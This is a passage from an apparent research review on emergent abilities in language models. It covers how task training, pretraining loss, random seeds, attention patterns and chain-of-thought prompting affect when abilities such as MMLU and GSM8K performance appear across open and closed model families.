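On MMLU, task training lowered the compute at which the ability emerges by a factor of 23, from about that of Pythia 6.9B to about that of Pythia 410M. Without this training, scores stay flat and then rise as compute increases, so a straight line fits them badly. After training on 64,000 examples, a straight line explains almost all the variation, so one could predict a large model's score fairly well from the scores of small ones. The ability would then hardly count as emergent by Wei and colleagues'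 definition.

Scores may still be flat at compute levels below the new point of emergence. Only the two smallest Pythia models, with 70 and 160 million parameters, fall in that range, and two models are too few to tell.

A 23-fold shift is larger than the 14-fold gap in compute between GPT-3 13B and 175B. A difference in task training could therefore account for a large difference in threshold between GPT-3 and an open family, or between two open families. Task training also affects how abrupt the rise looks, so comparing abruptness across families would require giving them the same task training.

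Changing the metric doesn't have the same effect as task training. The sharp rise on multiple-choice MMLU remained when Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues used the Brier score, a finer measure than accuracy. Performance on multiple-choice versions of ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag also rose sharply between about 10²² and 10²³ FLOPs under either measure. Neither benchmark showed such a jump in the cloze format, even when measured by accuracy.

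### Forecasting a threshold from smaller models

In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) used the same effect to test whether models still performing at chance can be used to predict when larger ones will start to succeed. They used checkpoints from each training run of the 3B, 7B and 13B versions of OpenLLaMA, an open reproduction of LLaMA.

The four tasks were MMLU, GSM8K, CommonsenseQA (multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge) and CoLA (judging whether a sentence is grammatical). Scale here means pretraining loss, L, which falls as models improve:

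performance = A · max(E − L, 0) + B

B is the score at chance, E is the loss at which performance starts to rise, and A is the slope. Fine-tuning on the task raises E, so weaker models with a higher loss can succeed. The more fine-tuning examples D there are, the larger the shift:

E(D) = k · log(D)^α + C

where k, α and C are constants to be fitted. The researchers fine-tuned checkpoints of the 3B model on various amounts of data and fitted both equations together. They then set D to the handful of examples in an ordinary few-shot prompt, which gives a forecast of where the threshold lies without fine-tuning. The 7B and 13B models showed where it really was.

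Snell and colleagues counted a forecast as successful if it was within 0.1 nats (the unit of loss) of the true threshold. They repeated the forecasts without the latest 3B checkpoints to see how early they could have predicted the threshold.

| Task | Furthest successful forecast, as a multiple of compute | Error with all 3B checkpoints (nats) | Error without the last one | Error without the last three |
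|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 4.3 | 0.041 | 0.043 | 0.664 |
| GSM8K | 3.9 | 0.022 | 0.069 | 0.110 |
| CoLA | 2.3 | 0.064 | 0.026 | 2.217 |
| CommonsenseQA | 1.9 | 0.003 | 0.985 | 0.616 |

With all the checkpoints, the method succeeded on every task. But leaving out just the last checkpoint made it fail on CommonsenseQA, with an error of nearly 1 nat, which is too large for a useful forecast. The choice of fine-tuning examples also mattered. The researchers had drawn two random samples of each size, and on CommonsenseQA the error was 0.035 nats when they used only one sample and 1.557 when they used only the other.

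The standard for success is also fairly generous. The researchers estimate from Meta's graphs that LLaMA-2 7B and 13B differ by only 0.075 nats, and 7B and 70B by 0.25. A forecast that is off by 0.1 nats could therefore be off by more than the difference between the 7B and 13B models.

A second experiment, more directly about transfer, compared two versions of OpenLLaMA that differ mainly in their training data. The second version gained the ability to answer MMLU questions at a higher loss than the first, with loss measured on the same outside text for both, and the method correctly predicted this order. So two open families with nearly the same design can have different thresholds because of their data. The size of the difference is less certain, since Lourie and colleagues showed that such comparisons can depend on the text used to measure loss.

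The researchers also forecast how large a LLaMA-2 model would need to be to start succeeding on APPS, a set of difficult programming problems. Even LLaMA-2 70B solved only 0.16% of them. Their method gave a threshold of about 325 billion parameters, with a likely range of 250 to 500 billion. They couldn't check the forecast because Meta never released a LLaMA-2 model of that size.

### Does fine-tuning reveal an ability or teach it?

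Weaker models may succeed after fine-tuning because they already had the ability and training only helped them use it, or because the fine-tuning data taught them something new. If they already had the ability, a model family that failed the test before fine-tuning had it without showing it. If the data taught them something new, equal scores after fine-tuning show only that the families learn equally well.

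On MMLU, most of the evidence favours the first explanation. The cloze results are the most convincing, because they show knowledge in the weaker models without any fine-tuning. Wang and Heckel (2026) also point out in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* that the practice data consists largely of reading-comprehension questions, so it seems unsuited to teaching the content of the test. Training on it nevertheless closed the gaps on multiple-choice ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag too.

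Snell and colleagues found that a very small change to a model's parameters moved the MMLU threshold about as far as full fine-tuning did. They used LoRA, which adds a simple correction to the model's weight matrices, and even the simplest possible correction (rank 1) had this effect. It seems unlikely that so small a change could store facts from MMLU's 57 subjects. Changing only the model's input did not move the threshold, whether by going from no examples to five in the prompt or by training a short artificial prefix while leaving the parameters alone. The researchers leave open whether fine-tuning reveals the ability or speeds up its development.

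In a broader study, *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) fine-tuned 61 open models separately for each of 24 benchmarks. They measured how closely the benchmarks' model rankings agreed using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. Fine-tuning raised average agreement from 0.52 to 0.76, so two benchmarks put about 88% of model pairs in the same order, up from 76%.

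A ranking of the base models before fine-tuning, based on how well they predicted new text from Wikipedia and two other sites, agreed closely with the benchmark rankings after fine-tuning (τ = 0.78). Fine-tuning therefore seems to bring out differences that were already in the base models. For instruction-tuned models, τ was only 0.51, probably because instruction tuning makes models worse at predicting ordinary text.

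Ruan and colleagues needed three components to describe open models well, so families could gain abilities in different orders. Zhang and colleagues found that after equal fine-tuning, a single component accounted for 86% of the variation in scores, up from 70%. Some of the apparent differences in what families are good at may therefore come from differences in task training, and families may gain abilities in more similar orders than it appears.

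The evidence for mathematics is more mixed. The GSM8K practice data contained 600,000 problems, enough to teach a model methods it didn't know, and the threshold was still falling after 320,000 examples. But a result from Wang and Heckel suggests that training can also bring out ability a model already has. They trained models on a single problem with a known answer, then on the test questions without the answers, rewarding a model when its answer matched the one it gave most often. This gives a model very little new information about mathematics, yet the base version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B almost caught up with versions fine-tuned for reasoning, which had been ahead by an average of 27 points.

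Some of those versions kept an advantage, notably the ones trained on outputs from the stronger model DeepSeek-R1, so that training seems to have actually taught them something. The content of the training data can also matter. When Wang and Heckel fine-tuned one small model on 1,000 examples from different datasets, its accuracy on 500 mathematics problems varied by over 16% depending on the dataset.

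The two explanations can both be partly true. *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026) reports that a fine-tuned model learned medical term codes faster and more accurately when the original model already had a weak association between the term and its code. In such cases, fine-tuning strengthens an association that is present but too weak to show up in a test. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) proposes formal definitions for distinguishing between teaching a model an ability and revealing one it already has.

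An open model's failure on MMLU is therefore weak evidence that the ability hasn't transferred, unless the model it is compared with had similar task training. GPT-4 had some training of this kind for GSM8K. But the experiments that equalized task training included only open models, and some companies make it hard for outsiders to fine-tune their closed ones. It is reasonable to guess that GPT-3 would fall on the same curve as Pythia, LLaMA-2 and Qwen after the same training, though these experiments didn't test this.

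## Training runs with saved checkpoints and repeated random seeds

Researchers can test checkpoints saved during a training run to see when an ability appears in a single model. They can also train the same model again to see whether the ability appears at the same point. Finished models can't provide this evidence, and OpenAI has released neither checkpoints nor repeated runs of GPT-3 or GPT-4, so the evidence comes entirely from open models and models that researchers trained themselves.

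To repeat a run, researchers change its random seed, the number that determines the model's random starting parameters and often the order of the training text. Repeating a run takes a lot of computing, so most studies of seeds use models with under a billion parameters. One 32B model described below took 20 days to train on 2,048 graphics processors and used about 4.8 × 10²³ FLOPs, somewhat more than GPT-3 175B. Most of the other models used far less. None of them is near GPT-4 in scale, so they can't show how abilities that first appeared in GPT-4 arise.

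### A threshold in pretraining loss

Du and colleagues at Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University trained 31 models on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. All used the same tokenizer and nearly the same architecture as LLaMA. The three main models had 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters and were trained on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens. The researchers tested a checkpoint about every 43 billion tokens. The other 28 models had between 300 million and 6 billion parameters and were trained on at most 500 billion tokens.

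Models of different sizes scored about the same on all 12 tests at the same pretraining loss, but the three main models' scores differed on most tests at the same training compute. Loss is therefore a better measure of scale than compute within this family.

On eight of the tests, including TriviaQA and HellaSwag, scores improved steadily as loss fell. The other four were MMLU, GSM8K, a Chinese translation of GSM8K, and C-Eval, a set of Chinese exam questions. Scores on these four tests stayed at chance until loss fell to about 2.2, whatever the model's size, and then began to rise. The 28 smaller models all stayed close to chance on them. Three BIG-Bench tasks from Wei and colleagues' list, including unscrambling words, also had a clear turning point.

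If loss determines performance, a large model early in training has the same abilities as a finished small model with the same loss. Abilities should then appear in the same order during one training run as across model sizes in a family, which makes checkpoints useful evidence about the effects of scale.

A fixed loss threshold can also explain why thresholds measured in parameters vary. For a fixed number of training tokens, loss falls with the number of parameters N roughly as

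L(N) = L∞ + (N₀/N)^α

where L∞ is the loss that ever larger models would approach, and N₀ and α are constants. If an ability appears once the loss drops below η, the model needs at least

N = N₀ · (η − L∞)^(−1/α)

parameters. Suppose, with invented numbers, that N₀ is 1 billion, α is 0.5, η is 2.2 and L∞ is 1.8. The threshold is then 6.25 billion parameters. If the developer trains on more text and L∞ falls to 1.7, it drops to 4 billion. This fits the pattern in which LLaMA models, trained on more text than GPT-3, do well on MMLU at smaller sizes.

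### Why a continuous score can improve below the threshold

Du and colleagues still found the MMLU threshold when they used continuous scores. The Brier score improved somewhat before the loss fell to 2.2, but they argue that this need not be progress on the task.

A model that is always certain of option A has an average Brier score of 1.5 on a test where each of the four letters is correct equally often. A model that always gives each option a probability of 25% scores 0.75. Lower scores are better, so a model can improve from 1.5 to 0.75 without learning anything about the questions. Only a score below 0.75 is better than uninformed guessing, and the models did not score below 0.75 until they passed the threshold.

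The same point weakens one part of Schaeffer and colleagues' case against emergence, their finding that jumps on four BIG-Bench tasks disappeared under the Brier score. Du and colleagues suspect that the graphs show the Brier score divided by the number of answer options. If they are right, only the largest model beat uninformed guessing on the four tasks, and the smaller models improved smoothly mostly because they spread probability better across the options.

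### LLaMA and Pythia did not test the threshold

Du and colleagues also looked at LLaMA and Pythia, and found that loss predicts scores within each family. This supports their general claim about loss, but it is not evidence for or against the threshold of 2.2.

For LLaMA, the researchers read losses and scores off the graphs in Meta's paper, which covered six question-answering and common-sense tests but not MMLU or GSM8K. Scores on three of the six had improved steadily in the researchers' own models, so there was no reason to expect a threshold on those three. Most of the LLaMA results fell on one curve, though early in training the 65B model did worse than smaller models with the same loss.

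The Pythia results on six other tests again fell on one curve. Even the largest Pythia model scores at chance on MMLU and GSM8K, so it never reaches the part of the curve where a threshold would appear. The researchers say that neither family can be used to study emergent abilities.

A loss of 2.2 is also not comparable across model families, because training logs report loss per token and tokenizers split text differently. If two models predict the same passage equally well, with a total error of 2,860 nats, but one tokenizer cuts it into 1,300 tokens and the other into 1,430, their losses are 2.2 and 2.0 nats per token.

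| | Total error | Tokens | Loss per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 2,860 | 1,300 | 2.2 |
| Model B | 2,860 | 1,430 | 2.0 |

If both models gained an ability at this point, researchers would record a threshold of 2.2 for one and 2.0 for the other. Differences in training data cause a similar problem.

Du and colleagues suggest measuring every model's loss on the same public text and correcting for vocabulary size. That would help but might not produce a universal loss threshold. Snell and colleagues found that two versions of OpenLLaMA began to improve on MMLU at different losses on the same text. Training on similar questions also shifts the MMLU threshold, so the value of 2.2 probably depends in part on how many exam-style questions the training text contained.

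### A sudden rise in a LLaMA-like model

The scores of the released LLaMA-2 models can't show whether the MMLU ability arrived suddenly. Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024), a team based mainly at Meta, came closer to answering this in *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*. They trained a model similar to LLaMA-2 13B from scratch on their own mixture of data and tested it during training.

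The model's MMLU accuracy jumped at about 800 billion training tokens, and so did a continuous measure, the probability it gave to the correct answer. By the 6ND formula, the jump came at about 6.2 × 10²² FLOPs, well inside GPT-3's MMLU interval of 2.3 × 10²² to 3.1 × 10²³.

Before the jump, the model did better in the cloze format, which has no lettered options, but afterwards it did better in the multiple-choice format. This suggests that the model already had some of the knowledge and suddenly learned to handle lettered options.

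Gu and colleagues saw the same sequence in a version of OLMo 7B at about 1.7 × 10²² FLOPs. The LLaMA-like model needed nearly four times as much compute. With only one run of each model, it isn't clear how much of the difference comes from the data, the model size or luck.

### The order in which abilities appear

To compare the order in which model families acquire abilities, researchers need many tasks and several models with saved checkpoints. In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested ten models with 410 million to 13 billion parameters on 91 short tasks. The models came from Pythia, OLMo-2, OLMo-3 and LLM360, a project that publishes its full training runs. They tested about 20 checkpoints from each model, covering at most the first trillion tokens of training.

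Fifty-three of the tasks were simple, such as copying a string, turning "run" into "running", naming a country's capital or working out who "she" refers to in a sentence. The other 38 combined simple operations. For instance, turning "run" into "RUNNING" requires both the "-ing" form and capital letters. The researchers counted a task as learned at the first checkpoint where the model got more than 80% of the answers right, which is a much stricter standard than scoring clearly above chance.

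They compared the orders using Spearman's rank correlation, which ignores when each model learned a task and looks only at whether it came first, second, third and so on. If d is the difference between a task's positions in the two models and n is the number of tasks, then, when no tasks are tied,

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

A value of 1 means identical orders, 0 means no relation and −1 means opposite orders. In the invented example below, the entries show how many billions of tokens each model needed, with its position in the order in brackets.

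| Task | Model A | Model B | d² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | 10 (1st) | 30 (1st) | 0 |
| Plurals | 40 (2nd) | 250 (3rd) | 1 |
| Translation | 90 (3rd) | 150 (2nd) | 1 |
| Capital cities | 200 (4th) | 900 (5th) | 1 |
| Two-step sums | 600 (5th) | 700 (4th) | 1 |

The squared differences add up to 4, so ρ = 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. Model B learned every task later than Model A, some of them several times later, but the two orders differ only by two swaps of neighbouring tasks.

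Across the 45 pairs of real models, the average correlation was 0.81, and the lowest was 0.64. Copying and simple questions about pronouns came early in all of the models. Changes of case, plurals and "-ing" forms came next, followed by translation, and many of the combined and harder tasks came last. Amber and Crystal, two LLM360 models, had a correlation of 0.87, even though Amber was trained mostly on ordinary language and Crystal on a mixture with much more code.

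Similarity in size seems to matter at least as much as model family. OLMo-2 1B learned tasks in an order closer to Pythia 1.4B's (0.92) than to OLMo-2 13B's (0.72). One likely reason is that Liu and colleagues tied all the tasks a model never learned for last place, and small models fail at many of the same tasks. Part of the agreement may therefore reflect which tasks were too hard, rather than the order in which the models learned the others.

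The agreement was much weaker when the researchers counted a task as learned once a model reached half or 80% of its own best score. The average correlation fell to about 0.5, and for some pairs it was below 0.1. This relative threshold is flawed because a model that never gets more than 10% of translations right would count as having learned translation at 5%, while a better model might have to reach 45%. The fixed threshold makes more sense for asking when an ability becomes usable, but the difference shows that whether models learn tasks in the same order depends partly on how learning is defined.

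Liu and colleagues also predicted that models would learn a combined task no earlier than its parts. This was true in 54 of 76 comparisons. In 19, models learned the combined task before one of its parts, and in three they learned it before both. All three involved finding a first letter. In the simple version of that task, the model had to give the first letter of a whole phrase, while the combined versions used single words, so the simple version may have been harder.

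These results are the best evidence that open model families gain abilities in a similar order. They don't show that GPT-3 followed the same order. The tasks are also much easier than MMLU or GSM8K, and the order in which models learn those harder tasks may depend more on what a developer puts in the training data.

### Phases in how models predict words

*Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, 2025) gives a more general reason to expect similar orders. It examined how models predict ordinary words, without testing any particular ability, using 1,418 checkpoints from models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters. The models included Pythia, open versions of GPT-2 and two non-transformer designs, Mamba and RWKV.

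The researchers compared each model's predictions with simple statistics. One was how common a word is in the training text. Another was how often it follows the previous four words. All the models went through three phases:

1. Their predictions came to depend heavily on how common each word is.
2. They relied less on overall frequency and more on the preceding words.
3. The changes slowed down and the pattern began to settle.

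Every model went through the phases in the same order, but at different times. Larger Pythia models generally reached them earlier than smaller ones, while the larger of the two GPT-2 versions reached them later. The larger models also moved further from simple word frequency. Runs that differed only in their random seed were almost identical.

Michaelov and colleagues suggest that predicting the next word may be the main cause of these phases. If so, GPT-3 probably went through them too, since it was trained on the same task. But the phases come at a much earlier stage of learning than most of the reported emergent abilities. Larger Pythia models began to outperform smaller ones on standard benchmarks only in the third phase, when these simple statistics explained less of the models' behaviour. The Mamba and RWKV models were also small, with at most 169 million parameters, and were trained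 on only about 2 billion tokens.

This study and the one by Liu and colleagues both find that abilities appear in a stable order but at varying times. That is some evidence that abilities appear in the same order in open models as in GPT models, but little evidence that they appear at the same scale.

### Training the same model again

An ability that appears in one 7B training run might not appear in another. How much this matters depends on whether researchers average scores over a whole test or look at individual skills.

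Repeated training runs give similar overall test scores. Madaan and colleagues trained ten models with the LLaMA-2 7B architecture, changing only the random starting parameters. They stopped each run at 210 billion tokens, about a tenth of what LLaMA-2 was trained on.

| Test | Average score of the ten models (%) | Standard deviation between models (points) |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU, multiple choice | 25.9 | 0.5 |
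| MMLU, cloze | 37.5 | 0.1 |
| HellaSwag | 70.1 | 0.1 |
| GSM8K | 4.1 | 0.5 |
| HumanEval | 11.9 | 1.8 |

All ten models scored close to chance on multiple-choice MMLU and well above chance in the cloze format. No random seed led a model to learn the letter format early. However, the runs ended well before the point at which the larger 13B model's score jumped, so they don't show whether ten models would all jump at the same time.

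van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, repeated complete training runs instead, using smaller models. They trained nine new versions of Pythia at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, which gave ten runs per size with the originals. Each run had different starting parameters and a different arrangement of the training text.

At every size, accuracy began to improve after about 1,000 training steps, or 2 billion tokens, and runs of the same size usually ended with similar scores. The exceptions were two of the ten 410M runs, in which the loss suddenly spiked and performance dropped. Someone who trained a single 410M model and got one of these runs could have underestimated how well models of that size usually perform.

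Two runs with similar overall accuracy could also get quite different questions right. van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement between runs on individual questions with Cohen's κ, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. κ settled at only about 0.5.

### Skills that a run either gains or misses

*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* explains how apparent thresholds could arise when results from repeated runs form clusters. Most of its evidence comes from transformers small enough to train many times.

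In one experiment, researchers trained models to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. They did 200 runs at each model size, and at many sizes the runs fell into two distinct groups, one that could do the longer sums and one that mostly couldn't. The share of successful runs rose gradually with model size, but the most common result jumped from failure to success. A researcher with a single run per size would usually see something close to the most common result.

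In a similar experiment on counting, performance rose almost in a straight line with model size when the researchers used one seed at every size, but jumped when they used another. The training data and all other settings were the same.

Size still mattered, because no addition model succeeded with fewer than three layers or, when the researchers varied width instead of depth, with fewer than two attention heads per layer. These minimums were well below the sizes at which most runs succeeded. So an ability can require a minimum model size, but the threshold in a published graph may be much higher.

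The MMLU experiment was less direct, because repeating the full training of a larger model would have cost too much. The researchers took Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, reset the last attention layer and the output layer to random values, and retrained each model 80 times on a mixture of news and MMLU practice questions. When practice questions made up 10% of the mixture, the 0.5B models split into two groups, one scoring near 0% and the other 25% or more. The 1.5B models all scored around chance or above.

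A score near 0% on a four-option test means the model isn't giving valid answers. The split was therefore mainly between models that had relearned the answer format and models that hadn't, and some of the "successful" models scored no better than guessing. This is good evidence that following the answer format can be an all-or-nothing skill, but weaker evidence about the knowledge and reasoning that MMLU is supposed to test, or about what would happen if someone repeated Qwen's original training.

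### Attention patterns that appear with an ability

In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for what changes inside a model when it gains a skill. They tested ten training runs of Pythia at each of the five sizes from 14M to 410M parameters on four elementary tasks. In one task, the model is given a sequence of numbers, then the same sequence without its last number, and has to supply the missing number. In another, it has to identify who receives something in a sentence about two people.

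The ability to complete the repeated sequence appeared at different points in different runs. Some runs of the smaller models never learned it, while all ten runs at both 160M and 410M parameters did. Larger models also learned it earlier on average. The probability of the correct answer stayed very low for much of training, then rose sharply between two neighbouring checkpoints. Probability is a continuous measure, so all-or-nothing scoring can't have caused the sharp rise.

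The rise coincided with a change in the model's attention heads, the parts of a transformer that control how much each token draws on each earlier one. Before the rise, the relevant heads spread their attention fairly evenly. Afterwards, one head focused on the previous token and another on the position in the first sequence that held the number to copy. Together, these patterns are enough to find the answer.

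Two changes that happen together need not be cause and effect, so the researchers tested this by patching:

1. They took the first checkpoint that gave the right answer and the one just before it.
2. They ran the same prompt through both and recorded the attention patterns in the later one.
3. They copied one head's pattern into the earlier checkpoint, left its parameters alone, and measured how much more likely the right answer became.
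4. They repeated this for every head, chose the 16 with the largest effects, and copied those patterns in together.

This produced most of the ability in a checkpoint that hadn't yet gained it. The earlier model lacked the attention pattern, but it could evidently already use the right information once its attention pointed to it.

The result is convincing for these prompts, but the researchers chose the 16 heads by their effect on the same prompt they used for the test. Across different prompts for the copying task in the 410M models, the sets of important heads overlapped by 23% on average. That is well above the 5% expected by chance, but it means the model used many different heads for different examples of the same task.

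Experiments on artificial data suggest why some patterns take so long to learn. Baherwani and colleagues trained small transformers to predict the next state of a row of coloured cells, in which each cell depends only on its immediate neighbours in the previous row. With rows of 512 cells, the models made no progress in 10,000 training steps. When the researchers biased the attention towards the relevant cells, the models learned almost immediately. Models with more attention heads also did better, perhaps because each head gives the model another chance to find the right pattern. This could explain why larger language models gain such skills earlier and more reliably.

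GPT-3, LLaMA-2 and Mistral 7B are all transformers with attention heads, so the same process could operate in all of them. Nobody outside OpenAI can test this on GPT-3, because the patching method requires access to its internals and checkpoints. The researchers caution that they studied only elementary abilities in models with under a billion parameters. Training the 410M model took about 7 × 10²⁰ FLOPs, roughly a thirtieth of the compute used to train GPT-3 13B.

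These random arrival times differ from the stable training that van der Wal and colleagues found in Pythia models of the same sizes, mostly because the two groups measured different things. Baherwani and colleagues followed single prompts, while the stable results were averages over hundreds or thousands of questions. If each run gains individual skills at different times, those differences can largely cancel out in the average. That would also explain why runs with similar scores disagree on so many answers.

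### How one run per size can show a threshold by luck

Most published model families, closed or open, have only one complete training run at each size. When a run either gains a skill or misses it, having one run per size can make the skill appear to have a sharp threshold when it doesn't.

Take an invented family with four sizes, in which the chance that a run gains the skill rises steadily: 20% at 1B, 40% at 3B, 60% at 10B and 80% at 30B. The developer trains one model of each size. The probability that the two smaller models fail and the two larger ones succeed is

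0.8 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.23

The other outcomes work out as follows:

| Result | Probability | What the graph seems to show |
|---|---|---|
| Only 30B succeeds | 15% | A threshold between 10B and 30B |
| 10B and 30B succeed | 23% | A threshold between 3B and 10B |
| All but 1B succeed | 15% | A threshold between 1B and 3B |
| All succeed | 4% | A threshold below 1B, if any |
| None succeeds | 4% | A threshold above 30B, if any |
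| A larger model fails where a smaller one succeeds | 39% | No clear threshold |

The family has a 54% chance of showing a clean jump somewhere between 1B and 30B, even though the chance of success rises by the same amount at every step. With ten runs at each size, the developer would expect about two, four, six and eight successes, and the gradual rise would be easy to see.

Suppose a second developer trains a model family with the same probabilities. If both families show a clean jump between two of their sizes, there is a 65% chance that the jumps will occur at different sizes. A reader might then conclude that the ability needs a larger model in one family than in the other, even though the difference is due to chance.

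Luck of this kind could have affected some comparisons between real model families. GPT-3 gained three-digit arithmetic at a size and compute where LaMDA had not, and MMLU scores jumped at different amounts of compute in OLMo 7B and the LLaMA-like 13B model. All of these results come from single runs. Luck is a much less likely explanation for large MMLU differences between finished models, such as the 19 points between LLaMA-2 7B and Falcon-7B, because the ten 7B runs by Madaan and colleagues differed by only about half a point. But all ten were still below the threshold for multiple-choice questions, and repeated runs are most likely to differ when only some have passed it. Nobody has yet published repeated runs that train a 7B model from random starting parameters past that threshold.

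## Step-by-step reasoning in small open models

Researchers introduced chain-of-thought prompting in 2022 and found that it helped only models with roughly 100 billion parameters. Open models with 7 billion parameters now benefit from it on grade-school mathematics, and some gain more than the largest closed models of 2022 did. Most of the change seems to come from how developers train small models. Later reinforcement learning experiments also show that a method can work on a model from one open family and fail on a model of the same size from another.

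### The original threshold

*Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the method with a problem like those in GSM8K. A cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more. How many does it have now?

| Solved example in the prompt | Model's response |
|---|---|
| Gives only the final answer | 27 (wrong) |
| Gives the steps, then the answer | 23 − 20 = 3, then 3 + 6 = 9, so the answer is 9 (right) |

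Writing out the steps lets the model do one small calculation at a time and use each result in the next. Wei and colleagues tested other explanations for the benefit on LaMDA 137B and PaLM 540B. Replacing the steps with a row of dots, which gave the model extra tokens but no content, didn't help, and neither did putting the steps after the answer.

They gave each model eight solved examples and compared its GSM8K scores with and without written steps.

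| Model | Direct answer (%) | With steps (%) |
|---|---|---|
| LaMDA 8B | 3.2 | 1.6 |
| LaMDA 68B | 5.7 | 8.2 |
| LaMDA 137B | 6.5 | 14.3 |
| GPT-3 6.7B | 4.0 | 2.4 |
| GPT-3 175B | 15.6 | 46.9 |
| PaLM 8B | 4.9 | 4.1 |
| PaLM 62B | 9.6 | 29.9 |
| PaLM 540B | 17.9 | 56.9 |

The smaller models wrote fluent but illogical steps and often failed to reach a usable answer. Even PaLM 62B made such mistakes. Asked how many 6-inch pieces someone can cut from 4 feet of wire, it multiplied 4 by 6 and answered 24. PaLM 540B converted the length to 48 inches and answered 8.

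Later that year, Wei and colleagues published a list of emergent abilities that puts the threshold for mathematics at LaMDA 68B, which was trained with about 1.3 × 10²³ FLOPs. It puts the threshold at PaLM 62B for chain-of-thought reasoning in several languages and for StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that require several facts.

The figure of 100 billion parameters was approximate. PaLM 62B gained 20 points on GSM8K, and PaLM 8B gained 1.5 to 4.3 points on three easier sets of word problems. The GPT-3 results are also weaker evidence about size than they appear, because all the models were InstructGPT versions whose sizes the researchers had to presume. OpenAI had fine-tuned the largest, text-davinci-002, on more recent data than the smaller ones, so the jump from 6.7B to 175B reflects a change in training as well as in size.

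Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, got a similar effect without solved examples. They added "Let's think step by step" after the question, let the model write its reasoning, then asked it for the final answer. This raised text-davinci-002's GSM8K accuracy from 10.4% to 40.7%, but smaller models didn't benefit. Wei and colleagues therefore list GPT-3 175B as the threshold for the zero-shot form.

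### GSM8K scores of LLaMA-2 and Mistral

Touvron and colleagues report GSM8K scores for several open families, with eight solved examples in the prompt and one answer per problem.

| Family | About 7B (%) | 13B (%) | 30B to 40B (%) | 65B or 70B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPT | 6.8 | – | 15.2 | – |
| Falcon | 6.8 | – | 19.6 | – |
| LLaMA | 11.0 | 17.8 | 35.6 | 50.9 |
| LLaMA-2 | 14.6 | 28.7 | 42.2 | 56.8 |

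Ruan and colleagues fitted one curve for chain-of-thought prompts and another for plain prompts. The LLaMA-2 scores are close to the chain-of-thought curve, which is above the plain-prompt curve at the level of LLaMA-2 7B. Chain-of-thought prompting therefore already helps this base model, which has about a tenth as many parameters as LaMDA 68B.

Each LLaMA-2 model scores about as well as a much larger closed model from 2022, though the 34B model is somewhat behind its counterpart:

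| Closed model, with steps | Score (%) | LLaMA-2 model | Score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LaMDA 137B | 14.3 | 7B | 14.6 |
| PaLM 62B | 29.9 | 13B | 28.7 |
| GPT-3 175B | 46.9 | 34B | 42.2 |
| PaLM 540B | 56.9 | 70B | 56.8 |

LLaMA-2 differs less from PaLM in training compute than in parameter count. LLaMA-2 13B has about a fifth of PaLM 62B's parameters but used just over half its compute. LLaMA-2 70B has about an eighth of PaLM 540B's parameters and used a third of its compute. LLaMA-2 7B used about a third less compute than LaMDA 68B and scored higher, so extra training explains some but not all of the change in the threshold.

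Meta's experiments show that parameter count is a poor guide to reasoning ability when a model hasn't been trained on enough data. While choosing a design for LLaMA-2, Touvron and colleagues trained three 30B models on only 150 billion tokens each, and these scored about 5% on GSM8K. The 34B LLaMA-2 model, trained on 2 trillion tokens, scored 42.2%, and even the 7B model did much better than the 30B test models. A researcher who had seen only the test models' scores might have concluded that a 30B model is too small to solve GSM8K problems.

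The kind of training text probably matters as well as the amount. Falcon-40B has three times as many parameters as LLaMA-2 13B but scored nine points lower.

Mistral 7B did better than LLaMA-2 13B in tests by Jiang and colleagues, who graded the most common of eight answers to each problem. LLaMA-2 7B scored 16.0% and LLaMA-2 13B scored 34.3%. These scores aren't directly comparable with Meta's, which used a single answer per problem, although using eight answers made little difference for LLaMA-2 7B.

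### How much written steps help, by model and task

Measuring how much written steps contribute to a model's score requires comparing its scores with and without them. Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024) made this comparison in *To CoT or not to CoT?*, using 20 datasets and 14 open and closed chat models. They prompted each model both to answer immediately and to reason first, without giving it solved examples. The table gives some of their GSM8K results.

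| Model | Direct answer (%) | With steps (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 7B Chat | 6.9 | 29.6 | 22.7 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 10.2 | 59.2 | 49.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 18.5 | 85.4 | 66.9 |
| Qwen 2 7B Instruct | 20.7 | 87.9 | 67.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | 37.0 | 85.6 | 48.6 |
| GPT-4o mini (closed) | 31.8 | 94.1 | 62.3 |
| GPT-4o (closed) | 58.8 | 95.8 | 37.0 |

When answering directly, Mistral 7B Instruct scores almost the same as text-davinci-002 did in the experiments by Kojima and colleagues. Step-by-step reasoning raises Mistral's score by 49 points, compared with 30 for text-davinci-002. The reported threshold of 175B parameters for zero-shot reasoning doesn't hold for Mistral 7B Instruct.

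The relation between model size and the benefit of step-by-step reasoning has also partly reversed. Llama 3.1 8B gains more from written steps than Llama 3.1 70B, because the larger model can already solve more of the problems without them. Once a model is good at a task, a larger gain from written steps no longer indicates greater ability.

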